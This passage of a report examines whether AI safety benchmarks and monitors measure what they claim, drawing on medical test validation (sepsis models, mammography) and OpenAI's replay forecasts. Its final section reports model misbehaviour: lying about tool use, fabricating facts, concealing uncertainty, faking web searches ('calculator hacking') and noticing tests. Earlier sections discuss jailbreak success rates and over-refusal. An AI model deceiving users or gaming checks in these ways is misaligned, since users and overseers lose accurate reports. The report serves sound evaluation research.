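Desai and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a much larger collection of 56 benchmarks (39 for safety and 17 for capabilities) and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, then set aside eight because the models' scores were too close together or too sensitive to formatting. Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, generally agreed on which models were better. Benchmarks of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often agreed only weakly, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero.

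A shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did. In a regression on the correlations between benchmarks, format had about twice the weight of concept (0.275 against 0.138). The formats were multiple choice, free responses that must match an answer key, and free responses graded by a language model. When the researchers distinguished only between grading by a language model and everything else, a shared concept no longer predicted higher agreement. One multiple-choice test of refusal produced rankings of models that were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from tests in which models actually refused requests. This resembles the ratings of schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty, where the method mattered more than the trait.

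### Tests that measure a different property

Desai and colleagues also checked whether some benchmarks fit a different concept better than the one they are meant to measure. The bias test BBQ has questions about ambiguous situations. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Across the 53 models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

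Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a commercial model. Accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model is unbiased, and BBQ also has a separate bias score.

Another bias test, DecodingTrust-Fair, has the opposite problem, because a model that knows more about real income inequalities may score worse. The model has to predict whether a described person earns more than $50,000 a year, and its score drops if its predictions differ by race or gender. Scores on the test had a strong negative correlation with scores on knowledge benchmarks.

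In 2024, Ren and colleagues gave the name "safetywashing" to the general problem of presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They found that many safety benchmarks ranked models in much the same order as a general capability score, as both Desai and colleagues and *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* report. The 2026 results are partly consistent with this, since rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another.

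A safety test whose scores correlate with general capability may still be valid, because more capable models may be safer in some respects, for example if their developers also spend more on safety training. But the test could also show progress when safety has not improved, so a developer who wants to claim progress in safety needs evidence that the score measures something beyond general capability.

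Some safety benchmarks pass this kind of check. Refusal benchmarks measure whether models decline harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks measure whether they decline harmless ones. Models that did well on the first tended to do badly on the second, as expected if caution affects both. OR-Bench also had much more in common with other over-refusal tests than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

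### One score for several behaviours

A single benchmark can also combine largely unrelated behaviours. Stewart and colleagues examined HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that reports one average score from five datasets. Four of the datasets seem to measure whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of these, models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average, which left too little variation to study, so the researchers focused on the fourth, HarmBench, with results for 81 models on 398 items.

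If a single tendency to refuse explained the results, a model's overall caution and an item's difficulty would be enough to predict whether the model passes that item. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. The best statistical model with one tendency gave the true outcomes a geometric mean probability of about 72%. A statistical model with three separate tendencies, for direct requests, requests within a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, raised this to about 77% and did better in all five repetitions of the experiment.

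Copyright was the most distinct of the three tendencies. It correlated with the other two at 0.45 and 0.60, while those two correlated with each other at 0.79. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it, which is different from whether it refuses a dangerous request.

About a quarter of the items concern copyright, so models with the same combined score can pose very different risks. Suppose one model refuses all 298 dangerous requests but reproduces all 100 copyrighted texts, while another reproduces none of the texts but complies with 100 of the dangerous requests. Both score 75%, but most people would consider the second far more dangerous.

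The evidence for separating the other two tendencies is weaker. Without the copyright items, the average probability rose only from about 75% with one tendency to 76% with two. Stewart and colleagues accept that this doesn't establish two distinct constructs.

Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall refusal scores. The two companies' models still passed 13 items at different rates. When the researchers matched the models separately on each kind of request, only one such item remained. Some apparent differences between the companies may therefore come from combining unlike items, although matching this way could also hide real differences. The results apply to HELM's version of HarmBench, in which two language models grade the responses. The researchers did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original grader.

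### Comparing attack success rates

Companies and researchers often compare systems by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed in provoking harmful behaviour. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such comparisons require the rates to estimate comparable quantities and each rate to be a valid measurement of its quantity.

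One published study reported that a new attack method succeeded on 89% of prompts and an older one on 31%. For the new method, the researchers collected 392 responses per prompt and counted a success if the most promising one was harmful. For the older method, they judged a single response. If each response to a prompt has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is about a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. Chouldechova and colleagues compare using these different measures to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

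The number of attempts can affect an attack's measured success rate more than the method does. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 160 unmodified prompts 50 times each on an older Llama model, using a setting that makes responses more random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as harmful. Another team had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model. The two teams used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they give little reason to think that the best method was much better than repeating the unmodified prompts.

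A grader's errors can also create a difference where none exists. If a system's true failure rate is α, and the grader flags a share *t* of real failures and a share *f* of acceptable responses, the expected score is:

*t* × α + *f* × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time, and a grader judges 80% of each system's responses correctly. The grader still gives them different average scores, 46% and 60%. This happens if it catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable responses, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second. A comparison can therefore be unfair even when the same grader scores both systems with equal accuracy, so the developer has to report both kinds of error for each system.

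This can happen with real models. Researchers who tested Claude 2.1 found that two graders often mistook one of its safe ways of responding for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

Some prompts labelled as harmful aren't harmful. One benchmark's list of prohibited requests included a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues also examined its ten prompts about political activities and found that only one of them would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. The benchmark's developers had reported attack success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but many of those successes may have been proper answers to reasonable questions.

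### Can two tests disagree and both be right?

Disagreement between tests doesn't prove that either is bad. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that when two tests of a construct disagree, the fault may lie in the first test, the second test or the construct itself. Desai and colleagues don't treat weak correlations as evidence that the tests are badly made, because many safety concepts have several dimensions and depend on the user, the task and the standard applied. One privacy test might measure whether a model reveals personal data from its training, and another whether it helps a stalker find someone's address. Both tests are reasonable, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

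This is a good defence of the individual tests, but it makes broad claims harder to support. If the two privacy tests measure different things, neither is enough to show that a model "protects privacy". The developer has to name the narrower behaviour that the test measured.

The defence is less convincing for the effects of format. If recognising a safe answer in a multiple-choice question and giving one in conversation are different abilities, the multiple-choice score is poor evidence about what users will receive. The defence also does not help when a grader gives two equally safe systems different scores, because both scores are supposed to follow the same definition. Researchers can separate these explanations by fixing one written definition, having several graders apply it to the same responses, and comparing their verdicts with those of experts.

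The findings also depend on which models the researchers tested. Correlations between tests tend to be higher when a sample contains extreme cases. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's sample, two of the three abliterated models consistently ranked among the least safe, and one ordinary model, Gemma 2, consistently ranked among the safest. The rankings of the models in between varied much more, and one finance model moved nine places depending on the prompts and grader. There would probably be less agreement between tests in a sample of similar models, which are the ones customers are most likely to be choosing between.

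None of the three samples was random. The 13 models were all open, and the ordinary chat models among them were small, so the results may not hold for the leading commercial models. Models from one developer share data and training methods, so 53 or 81 models provide less evidence than that many independent ones would. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by grouping models into families, and found similar patterns in models released before and after October 2024. Developers who believe a benchmark works better for current models can repeat the analyses if they have item-by-item results from enough different models.

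## How does medicine validate a test?

Medical researchers validate a test in stages. They check first that it measures something correctly, then that the measurement identifies or predicts an illness in a particular group of patients, and finally that patients do better when doctors use it. A test can pass one stage and fail the next. It can also do well in its developer's evaluation and much worse at another hospital, as a widely used model for predicting sepsis did.

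### What each stage establishes

Most of the sequence in Goldsack and colleagues' V3 framework is older than the framework. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had already supported a similar model for genetic tests, called ACCE after its four parts: analytic validity, clinical validity, clinical utility, and ethical, legal and social implications.

| Stage | Question | What a pass leaves open |
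|---|---|---|
| Verification (V3 only) | Does the device record the raw signal correctly? | Whether the software turns the signal into a correct measurement |
| Analytical validation | Does the test correctly measure, say, a heart rate or a gene variant? | Whether the measurement has anything to do with an illness |
| Clinical validation | Does the result identify or predict the illness in the people who will take the test? | Whether anyone benefits from knowing the result |
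| Clinical utility | Do people do better with the test than without it? | Whether they would also do better elsewhere, or after the test changes |

For the suicide-risk filter, the 500-message suite is some evidence of analytical validity, and the field study is clinical validation. Nobody in the example has studied whether the filter reduces harm.

*ACCE Reviews of Genetic Tests* (Palomaki, McClain and Haddow, 2005) describes a test that couples planning a child can take for mutations that cause cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that a child can have only if both parents carry a mutation. Laboratories correctly identified about 98% of samples with a mutation and 99.7% of samples without one, so analytic validity was high. But the standard panel of mutations could identify only 78% of non-Hispanic white carrier couples and 42% of African American carrier couples. A laboratory can read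 every mutation on the panel correctly and still miss couples whose mutations are not on it, much as a test suite misses hazards that are not on its list. On clinical utility, Palomaki and colleagues found that the methods and data needed to judge the effects of screening did not exist, although a national conference had recommended in 1997 that the test be offered.

According to the CDC's *Introduction to ACCE*, evaluators begin an ACCE evaluation only after they have settled which disorder the test is for and in which setting it will be used. The cystic fibrosis panel's sensitivity varies by population, so no single figure can be given unless the population is stated.

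To be useful, an accurate test also has to change what somebody does. *A Systematic Review of the Value Assessment Frameworks* describes Fryback and Thornbury's 1991 framework as the first of its kind. The framework puts two steps between accuracy and patient outcomes: the result's effect on the doctor's thinking and its effect on treatment. Likewise, the filter's accuracy makes no difference to users if nobody reads its flags.

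### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Clinicians judged all 10,000 people in the filter's field study:

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 80 of 575, or 13.9%.

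A customer who hears that the filter has 95% specificity might expect about one flag in twenty to be wrong. In fact about seventeen in twenty are wrong. The filter makes few mistakes per person, but there are 99 people without risk for every person at risk, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. The general formula is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

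Prevalence is the share of people who have the condition. Suppose the company had tested the same filter on 5,000 people at risk and 5,000 others. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would have flagged 4,000 of the first group and 250 of the second, and 94.1% of its flags would have been right. If only one person in a thousand were at risk, 1.6% of its flags would be right. A seller can therefore raise the positive predictive value in its brochure by choosing the mix of test cases, without improving the product.

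Overall accuracy is no better as a summary. The filter classified 94.85% of the people correctly, but a filter that never flagged anyone would have classified 99% correctly.

Whether a positive predictive value of 13.9% is acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. Six unnecessary messages for every useful one do little harm if the chatbot only shows a helpline number, but the same rate is alarming if each flag sends the police to someone's home. Goldsack and colleagues similarly distinguish screening, where high sensitivity is valuable because it means few missed cases, from diagnosis, where high specificity matters more. They therefore reject any single accuracy threshold for all clinical validation.

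Many tests produce a score, and the user chooses the threshold at which a score counts as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also raises more false alarms. Researchers often summarise performance over all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so a test with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when the condition is rare.

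### Reference standards

All these figures depend on knowing who is really at risk. Medical researchers compare a test against a reference standard, which is the best available judgement of the truth. They often call it a "gold standard", but Goldsack and colleagues warn that this means "nothing more than the best available measurement per consensus". A sleep diary, for example, records when people remember falling asleep, which may be very different from when they actually fell asleep.

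They also warn against checking a new device only against its predecessor, because errors can build up over several generations. AI developers run the same risk when they check an automated grader against an older grader's labels.

Even a good reference standard gives misleading results if researchers apply it to the wrong cases. Suppose 60 of the 100 at-risk people in the field study wrote openly about suicide and 40 only hinted at it. The filter caught 59 of the first group and 21 of the second. A study that included only the first group would find a sensitivity of 98% instead of 80%. Epidemiologists call this spectrum bias. It can also inflate specificity, for example if everyone without risk in the study is asking for recipes and nobody is grieving or quoting song lyrics about death.

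Verification bias arises when researchers apply the reference standard only to some people, usually those with a positive result. If the clinicians had read only the 575 flagged conversations, they would have found 80 people at risk and no missed cases. They could then have wrongly reported a sensitivity of 100%, although the positive predictive value would still have been correct. The remedy is to check some unflagged conversations as well. This takes a lot of reading because only 20 of the 9,425 unflagged people were at risk, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about two of them.

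### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure in response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software for more than half of US hospitals, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

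Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Researchers at the University of Michigan, who had not built the model, then tested it on new data from another setting, which is called external validation. They found an AUROC of 0.63 on nearly 40,000 hospital stays, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021). The model flagged 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

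Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the difference to the reference standard. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to patients.

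Epic disputed the study. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The point about thresholds is fair for false alarms, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds already missed, and the choice of threshold can't explain a low AUROC. The 183 patients are a potential benefit, amounting to about one for every 38 patients flagged.

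Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the result depended on timing. They scored the same model on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays in three ways:

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
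| Only those before clinicians ordered related tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model uses antibiotics as one of its inputs, so part of its apparent skill came from clinicians' own suspicions. Researchers call this label leakage. Part of the drop also came from having less information about a patient early in a stay, since a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Whatever the cause of the drop, an alert that comes after the doctor has ordered antibiotics is of little use.

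Other hospitals had similar trouble. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits in Texas. Within six hours of an alert, the model had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6%. Its specificity was 95.3%, and 97.7% of the patients without an alert did not have sepsis. A simulated alert that fired at random did slightly better on those last two measures, scoring 95.5% and 98%. When few patients have a condition, almost any test that rarely flags people will do well on both.

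The model's performance also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

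Epic's strongest defence would be better patient outcomes. After the study by Kamran and colleagues, the company told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had published on the model's positive impact on patients. In one before-and-after study, the odds of death from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) consider that study open to serious bias. It identified patients from billing codes, and staff watching for sepsis may diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if nobody's treatment improves.

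### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version in 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The researchers found 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the developer's figures held up. To compare the sites, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

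| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Alert threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value per prediction, over four hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

Version 2 outperformed version 1 on every measure at every site. At the same sensitivity, version 1 had a positive predictive value of 7% to 14% per encounter. But even at the best site, about three-quarters of the patients version 2 flagged did not develop sepsis.

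A threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of the hospital's cases, and if MetroHealth had used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would have had more false alarms. Each site had tuned the model on its own patients but still needed to choose its own threshold.

The last two rows of the table differ because one counts patient encounters and the other counts individual predictions, which the model makes every 15 minutes. If the model flags a patient on Monday and sepsis begins on Tuesday, the encounter counts as a success, but Monday's alert counts as false when sepsis must begin within four hours. Counted per prediction, staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours. The per-encounter figure is more relevant to deciding whether to put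 a patient on a watch list, and the per-prediction figure is more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to act now.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap. The researchers ran version 2 without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when they scored each stay once and 0.62 when they scored each prediction, and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%. Scoring by stay makes the model look better partly because it ignores early false alarms in patients who develop sepsis later. Hospitals often silence an alert for some hours after it fires. When the researchers simulated this, the AUROC for predictions dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct alarms.

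The 60% sensitivity in Wong and colleagues' study also excludes some patients. Without a blood count, the model can't make reliable predictions in the first hour, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model detected about 42% of Michigan's cases.

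The reference standard had limits too. The researchers counted sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an untreated patient with sepsis counted as a non-case, and an alert for that patient counted as a false alarm. The alerts were also live, so an alert could prompt the orders that later made it count as correct. Wong and colleagues think this had little effect, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived.

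Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They tested version 2 against three official definitions of sepsis in the same 198,494 encounters. Depending on the definition, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. The definition that gave the highest AUROC did not give the highest positive predictive value, so a vendor could choose the definition that favored the measure it wanted to advertise.

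Version 2 seems to depend less than version 1 on clinicians' suspicions. At the four health systems, its AUROC fell by at most 0.03 when Wong and colleagues excluded predictions made after clinicians had acted. Under the definition of sepsis on which Epic had trained the model, Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they excluded predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. But the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded predictions made after the first lactate test, another common sign that clinicians suspect sepsis.

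Even an alert that comes before a patient meets the definition of sepsis may be late by clinical standards. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the definition that many models are trained to predict. At Emory, version 2's correct alerts came a median of 1.9 hours before that point. Eight written cases are a small basis, but they suggest that a model can predict its label well and still alert clinicians too late to help.

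### A trial with outcomes

None of these sepsis studies randomly assigned patients to care with or without the model, so they can't establish whether it saves lives. By contrast, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of breast screening in about 106,000 women in Sweden. The trial compared radiologists who used AI with the usual practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram.

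Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. Doctors can't biopsy every woman with a clear mammogram, so the trial also had to count cancers found between screenings. When a reference standard is too invasive to use on everyone, medical researchers usually deal with verification bias by waiting to see who becomes ill.

The rate of cancers found between screenings is closer to what patients care about than the detection rate, because it includes cancers that screening missed. This rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is strong evidence that screening with AI finds more cancers and weaker evidence that it misses fewer, but it does not establish that fewer women will die. Some of the additional cancers may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm.

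The trial tested radiologists using the software, so its results don't apply to software that reads mammograms on its own. An AI company that sells a filter should likewise test the whole system, including the people who respond to flags.

### Which medical rules carry over to AI?

The comparison with medical tests is closest for filters, monitors and automated graders, because they are tests too. A chatbot that talks to people in distress is more like a treatment. Measuring how well it recognises risk is useful, but the closest medical equivalent to testing whether it is safe for them would be a trial of what happens to the people who use it.

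Several of medicine's rules apply to filters unchanged. The seller of a filter can name the intended users in advance, include borderline cases, have experts check some unflagged conversations, and report the positive predictive value at a realistic prevalence. The seller can also let customers test the filter on their own data and choose their own thresholds. The Epic results support this last step, because the same software needed a threshold of 14 at one site and 37 at another. The thresholds needed for a general chatbot and a student counselling service may differ just as much.

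Checking is impractical when a hazard is very rare. If one conversation in a million contains a dangerous request, reviewers would have to read about 100 million conversations to find 100 cases. Researchers can add known cases to the sample instead, but then they have to correct the positive predictive value for the artificially raised prevalence, and they still don't know whether the added cases resemble real ones.

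Medicine's timetable doesn't suit AI either. Wong and colleagues published their study more than three years after Epic released version 2, while AI developers often replace a model within months. Goldsack and colleagues offer a partial solution. When the algorithm changes but the sensor doesn't, they require a new analytical validation, which researchers can run on stored data. The filter company could likewise run each new version on the 10,000 stored conversations and compare its flags with the clinicians' verdicts.

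This works less well for a chatbot, because what a user writes next depends on the chatbot's last reply. A developer can't tell from stored conversations how a conversation with the new model would have gone. The developer could instead run an outcome trial on one version and use regression tests with a stated margin to argue that later versions are no worse. That argument weakens as the versions diverge, and it assumes that the regression tests measure whatever produced the good outcomes.

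Some AI hazards have a reference standard. If a model writes code to break into a computer, testers can run the code and see whether it works. For suicide risk, the standard is expert judgement, and the psychiatrists in the Stanford experiment disagreed most on those cases. Developers can at least report results under more than one definition, as Dutta and colleagues did for sepsis.

When no reference standard exists, Goldsack and colleagues say that evidence of clinical validity and utility becomes more important, so researchers should rely more on how the measurement relates to what happens to patients. This advice fails for catastrophic harms, because no responsible developer would wait to see whether people who got past a safeguard went on to build a weapon.

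Deliberate attacks are the hardest case for the medical approach. Sensitivity is an average over the patients in a study, and it is useful because the next patients will probably be similar. Attackers, however, look for the requests a filter misses, so a filter that catches 80% of harmful requests in a study may catch almost none from a persistent attacker. Prevalence can also change quickly, because one person with a script can send thousands of harmful requests in a day. Drug testing in sport is a closer comparison than hospital medicine, because athletes who cheat can time their doses to avoid detection.

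## Do tests before release predict behaviour after release?

Tests before release can predict some kinds of misbehaviour after release, but the published evidence is recent and mixed. OpenAI researchers replayed old ChatGPT conversations with new models to forecast how often those models would misbehave. When a behaviour was about to become much more or less common, the forecasts usually had the direction right, but the predicted rates were on average no better than assuming no change. Tests designed to elicit serious misconduct are harder to use as forecasts, because newer models often suspect that they are being tested.

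### Stating a rate in advance

In predictive validation of an AI model, the developer first predicts how often a failure will occur in real use. It then fixes the definition of the failure, the grader and the method of sampling conversations. After the release, it uses these to measure the failure rate in real conversations and compares that rate with the predicted one.

Without the freeze, a developer could adjust the measurement until it matched the forecast. Suppose the company that made the suicide-risk filter had predicted that it would miss 2% of people at risk. When the field study found that it missed 20%, the company could decide that the 40 people who only hinted at suicide had not been at risk. The filter missed one of the other 60, so the forecast would look correct.

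A forecast should also be compared with the simple assumption that the new model will behave like the old one. That assumption can be hard to beat, because behaviour often changes little between versions. If the old model produces hateful text in 20 of every 100,000 responses and the new one in 21, a forecast of 24 is close to the truth but less accurate than assuming the rate would stay at 20.

### How OpenAI replayed old conversations

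Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied four releases in the GPT-5 series. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then wrote the next reply. Because real users wrote the messages, predicting behaviour after release from these tests requires a narrower assumption than usual, namely that people will ask the new model much the same things they asked the old one.

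An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5 graders then counted instances of 20 known kinds. Eleven involved prohibited or harmful content, such as hateful text. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done. After each release, the researchers ran the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

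The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, the only model for which the researchers made their forecasts before seeing the outcomes. They analysed the earlier releases retrospectively.

They compared the replays with two other ways of predicting behaviour after release. One was to use a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI reports on in its system cards, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The other was to assume that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model.

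### What the forecasts got right

In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replays predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). For changes of this size across all 20 behaviours, the replays predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

Three of the six misses from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. No model produced any extremist content in response to those prompts, so the test could not rank the models on it. In real use, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.1 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5 to 2.0 with GPT-5.1.

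Counting only large changes favours the replays. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the replays were right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times. Over all 27 cases, the replays were right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times. Small changes matter less, but a developer can't know before release which changes will be large.

Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, across 20 behaviours and three releases. A high correlation is easy to get here, because GPT-5.4's rates ranged from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000 responses, and behaviours that are common in one model tend to be common in the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for predictions from the replays and 0.87 for predictions that reuse GPT-5.2's rates.

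### What the forecasts got wrong

These are six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
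| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues correctly anticipated a threefold rise in lying about tools. Their worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. They predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast.

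The researchers had registered in advance a statistical test that scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of cases. The replays scored better than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Their better score on lying about tools almost exactly offset their worse score on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. The replays came closer than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

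The timing of the forecasts weakens the evidence further. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. After the release, they made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the April forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but not entirely before release. The March forecasts did not significantly outperform either baseline (p = 0.64 against no change and p = 0.13 against the difficult prompts).

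The April forecasts initially outperformed the difficult prompts (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected an error in the figures for the difficult prompts, which improved the prompts' performance and weakened the result to p = 0.047. They do not treat the corrected result as confirmation. They also found that someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. With that error, the replays appeared to outperform the no-change forecast, though not significantly (p = 0.20), and correcting it reversed the order.

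To find the source of the forecasting errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The prompts and the model were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come mainly from the replay software. This difference explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed what the researchers suspect was the main fault, a sampling system different from the one that serves users, but another forecast is needed to measure how much the fix helps.

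### What the replays leave out

The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and products that developers built on the models. People may well choose a temporary chat for the subjects they least want recorded, so the forecasts could be least reliable for sensitive topics.

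Each replay produces only one reply. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but a single new reply still can't reveal a harm that the new model would cause gradually over a conversation, such as dependence.

The researchers used the same graders on the replays and on real conversations, so the two rates are comparable, but comparing them doesn't test the graders for errors. If a grader misses half of all cases in both sets, the forecast can match the outcome exactly while both are half the true rate. OpenAI had already validated these graders for its system cards, but the match is no further evidence that they are accurate. Several of the categories also depend on what a model writes in its reasoning, so a model that stopped writing down its doubts would appear to fabricate fewer facts.

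Replaying conversations before release cannot reliably detect rare harms, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a million replays. The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour above a rate of about 0.003%, and found none. They could still have missed a new kind that affected 28 responses per million. The 0.003% figure also depends on their audit finding anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample. Their only positive control for this is calculator hacking, which the audit would have caught before GPT-5.1's release.

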